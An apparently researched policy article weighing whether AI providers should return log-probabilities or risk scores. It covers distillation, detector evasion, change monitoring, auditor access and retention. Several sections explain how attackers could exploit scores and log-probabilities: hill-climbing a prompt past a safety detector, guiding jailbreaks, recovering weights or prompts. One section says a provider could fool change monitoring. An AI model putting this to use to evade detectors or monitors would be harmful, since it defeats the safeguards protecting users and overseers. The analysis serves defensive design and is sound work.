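| A risk score from the provider | Get a ready-made warning, based on the provider's idea of harm | Can test the score, but not how the provider computes it | Get feedback on how to evade the detector |

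### What restriction protects

The best argument for restriction is that a provider can't take back data it has released, or foresee what people will do with it. OpenAI was already offering log-probabilities and logit bias when Carlini's group showed that the two together could be used to recover a layer of a model's weights. Someone may yet find a similar attack that uses only a list of 20 tokens and their log-probabilities. A provider also can't easily tell a developer who wants log-probabilities for a detector from a customer who wants them to guide a jailbreak. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the harm from a few extra successful jailbreaks might outweigh the convenience to thousands of developers.

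But attackers have good alternatives to token probabilities. Programs such as X-Teaming can jailbreak a model using only its text, and competitors can train their own models on its written answers. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, this kind of training transferred nearly all of the original model's skill.

The same group's results suggest that reporting more than ten tokens gives little extra help to a competitor that uses a good training method. The group trained students on lists of different lengths and measured how far each student's probabilities diverged from the teacher's. With a simple training method, the divergence fell from 3.15 for one reported token to 0.69 for 100. With a better method, it was 0.36 for ten tokens and 0.40 for 100. A provider that already returns ten tokens therefore probably adds little distillation risk by returning 20, which is about the number SPD needs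 to work well.

Short lists protect some models less than others. Many companies sell fine-tuned versions of public models, and an attacker who has the public original can use it to estimate the hidden values. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some margin ρ. If τ is the lowest reported logit, a hidden token u can then score no higher than:

min( τ, original logit of u + ρ )

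In the earlier example with raw logits of 10 and 5, the 1,000 hidden tokens could have held up to 87% of the probability. If the public model gives each hidden token a logit of −2 and ρ is 2, each hidden logit is at most 0, and the hidden tokens can together hold no more than 4.3%. But the attacker can't check the assumption for tokens the API hides, and it failed in the group's experiments when the fine-tuning was heavy.

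### Noticing when a model changes

Log-probabilities also let customers check whether they are still getting the same model. This matters to anyone running a detector, since a threshold set on one version may be wrong for the next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very cheap way to check. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

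The same request doesn't always return the same numbers, partly because a server processes it together with other customers' requests. The group therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's averages before and after, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in one period and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3 in the next, S is 0.2. To see whether chance could explain a difference that large, the software repeatedly shuffles all the readings into two random groups and recalculates S. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.2 or more, the model has probably changed.

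Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They compared it with a set of multiple-choice algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of written answers. The costs are for hourly checks of one model at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
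| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability method's lead over the algebra questions in AUC is within the margin of error, so its clearest advantage is its lower cost. It also detected smaller changes, reliably revealing the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions worked only when at least one in 16 was removed and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were. The group reports detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. In one test model, an ordinary step changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as a LoRA step did.

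The low cost allowed the group to monitor 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. At the prices above, a year of this monitoring would cost about $26, compared with about $63,000 for the algebra questions. The group found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

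No provider confirmed any of these changes. The group asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial change to how the provider turned tokens into text. The group may also have missed smaller changes, because it counted only very large shifts.

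A provider could also evade this kind of monitoring by recognising the letter "x" and returning stored values. But the main obstacle is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. In 2025, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that the group could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them. The method can't monitor models that return none, such as GPT-6 Astra.

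### Rounding and noise

A provider could make the log-probabilities it returns less exact, for example by rounding them. Rounding loses the most information about tokens that are almost certain. In Chen and colleagues' example, Llama 2's confidence was about 0.99998 for both a benign prompt and an attack. Rounded to four decimal places, both log-probabilities are zero. A developer could get around this by adding up the probabilities of the other listed tokens, because a log-probability of around −11 loses very little when rounded.

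Noise affects different uses very differently. If the provider adds fresh random noise to every response, averaging n responses divides the typical error by √n. Suppose there is enough noise that a customer has to average 100 responses to get a usable value:

| Use | Cost without noise | Cost with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking changes to one model for a year | $0.14 | $14 |
| Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $80,000 |
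| Checking one live prompt | 1 request | 100 requests |

Change tracking would remain cheap, but the attack on the model's width would become expensive. The noise would hinder a live detector most, because no service can send each prompt 100 times before answering. These are rough calculations, and an attacker might find a more efficient way to remove the noise than simple averaging.

The provider could instead add the same noise whenever it receives the same prompt. Repeating a request would then not help an attacker remove the noise, although the attacker could try small variations of the prompt. This would barely affect change tracking, because the same error would appear before and after a change and cancel out. Noise is therefore a reasonable compromise for a provider that wants to let outsiders check its models, but a poor one for developers who want to detect attacks.

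### Whether a risk score helps attackers

A provider could also run the detector itself and return only its score, as OpenAI does with its moderation scores. A score reveals much less about the model's weights or hidden instructions than a list of log-probabilities does. This approach also works for reasoning models, and the provider can calculate the score from hidden states that it would never release.

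Revealing a detector's score can help an attacker evade the detector. Suppose a blocked prompt needs ten small improvements to pass, and one random edit in five is an improvement. An attacker who sees the score can keep each edit that lowers it and will need about 50 tries. Without the score, the attacker learns only that the prompt was blocked and has to get all ten edits right at once, which has a chance of about one in ten million per try. Real detectors are more complicated than this, and attackers can make better than random guesses, but the score still makes the search easier.

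An attacker has to get a prompt past the detector and also get a harmful answer from the model. A risk score indicates how close the prompt is to passing the detector, and log-probabilities indicate how close the model is to complying. An attacker would want both, so a provider that returns log-probabilities has more reason to be careful about returning risk scores.

Developers don't have to show the score to their own users, which keeps it from an attacker who has only the finished product. But anyone who can open a developer account can still practise against the score. The provider could instead return broad bands such as "low", "medium" and "high", or send developers a daily summary. Bands would hide most small improvements from an attacker, but they would also stop a bank and a children's app from choosing their own thresholds. The provider could also return exact scores and look for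 accounts that send many similar prompts with steadily falling scores. A researcher could compare these options by giving the same attack program exact scores, bands or only the decision to block, and counting how many tries it needs with each.

### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators who check a model for dangerous behaviour often need more access than any public API offers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that text alone is a poor basis for an audit. Nobody can try every prompt, so auditors may miss rare failures and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If a service refuses a request, the auditor doesn't know whether the model would have refused without the service's detector, and so can't tell what would happen if someone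 evaded it.

Casper and colleagues class token probabilities as "grey-box" access, between text alone and full access to the weights, but most of their argument is about deeper access. In their comparison of audit techniques, probabilities add only one technique, a search for adversarial prompts guided by those probabilities, while gradients, internal values and fine-tuning add several more. For example, if no classifier can tell a user's politics from the model's internal values, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' political views than any number of sample answers. The paper therefore makes a strong case for giving selected auditors deep access, and a much weaker one for returning log-probabilities to every customer.

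*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats log-probabilities as a separate level of access. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and notes that this level avoids some risks of stronger access. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum can still be too little for some audits.

Auditors can get deeper access without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that run an auditor's code on the model without letting anyone copy the model. They also suggest that auditors work under supervision at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site, and follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They warn that even an interface that never returns weights may return enough other data to reconstruct them.

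Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements of this kind in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had a team with "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the team's access to internal tools as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Whether METR can see token probabilities therefore depends on what those tools show. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, including model architecture. That category could cover a model's width, which METR could work out from enough log-probabilities.

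OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can spend six weeks using a handful of models, reading their unedited reasoning, and reviewing selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents. The terms don't mention token probabilities. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a request for token probabilities would become public.

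These terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access.

Evaluators may need other things more than token probabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development, and log-probabilities from that model wouldn't make the tests any earlier. They would be more useful for checking detectors. For example, an evaluator with access to a closed reasoning model's token probabilities could test whether MULI works on the model's thinking tokens. Outsiders can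 now run that test only on open models.

When only vetted evaluators have access, the public depends on what they are allowed to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers judge the conclusions but doesn't let them check the evidence. By contrast, anyone with a few dollars can repeat Chauvin's measurements on an API that returns log-probabilities.

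Attackers can also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. If the key had also given access to full probability distributions, they could have collected those too. A provider can limit this risk by tying special access to particular devices, or by requiring evaluators to work on site, as OpenAI does.

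### Scoring a prompt and storing the result

A detector can score a prompt while the model processes it, block or allow the answer, and keep no data afterward. The loss of privacy is then small, because the provider has to process the prompt anyway to answer it. The main risk to the user is that a false alarm blocks a harmless prompt.

A company that stores full probability distributions instead of text, in the name of data minimisation (keeping no more personal data than a task requires), can still be storing the prompt in another form. Morris and colleagues reconstructed prompts from such distributions. Traces of a single changed word survived even when they stored the probabilities at 16-bit precision.

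It also takes up far more space than the text. The table's figures are based on two bytes per number and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 64-token prompt, the longest that Morris's group tried to recover, is about 250 bytes of English text.

| What the provider stores | Size | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution at one position | 64,000 bytes | Often the whole prompt, or something close to it |
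| SPD's 250 numbers | 500 bytes | Unclear without a direct test |
| One risk score | 2 bytes | How dangerous the prompt looked |

Morris's result doesn't show that anyone could recover a prompt from SPD's numbers, because the method relied on knowing which token each probability belonged to, which SPD doesn't record, and did poorly without most of the distribution. This suggests that SPD's numbers are safer to keep, but 500 bytes is more than enough room for a short prompt, so their size alone doesn't rule out reconstruction. To find out whether it's possible, researchers would have to train a reconstruction model on exactly the numbers a detector stores. ProbGuard's inputs call for more caution because they include the likely words at the start of the answer, and answers often begin by restating the question.

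Even if nobody can turn the stored numbers back into text, someone with those numbers and access to the same model could test a guess by running a suspected prompt through the model and looking for a match. A close match across 250 numbers would be strong evidence. A match on a single two-byte score would be weaker evidence, because the score has only 65,536 possible values, and in a log of a million prompts an average of 15 would share each value. A score can still be sensitive if it is attached to a name, because it records that the provider's software rated that person's message as dangerous.

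Providers' retention rules can treat text and safety scores differently. In 2025, OpenAI kept API prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and approved customers could choose zero data retention, which kept their content out of those logs. If Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged text, its rules that year allowed it to keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It could also keep classifier results from customers with zero-retention agreements. Companies often revise these rules, so customers should check their current contract, including whether "results" means a single score or the numbers behind it.

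Zero retention doesn't prevent live detection, but it makes the detector harder to improve. The provider can't review a flagged prompt, retrain on an attack it missed, or see that one account has sent forty versions of the same request. A daily count of flags per account would solve the last problem and reveal almost nothing about what anyone wrote. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an account that sends 10,000 benign prompts a day should get about ten flags, so 60 flags would stand out. They might still be false positives, because a developer who puts the same unusual instructions in front of every prompt could trigger the detector repeatedly.

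Withholding log-probabilities can also reduce users' privacy. A developer who can't get them may send each prompt to a second company's model for scoring, which creates another copy of the user's words under that company's retention rules. Developers can avoid this by running the second model on their own computers, if they can afford to.
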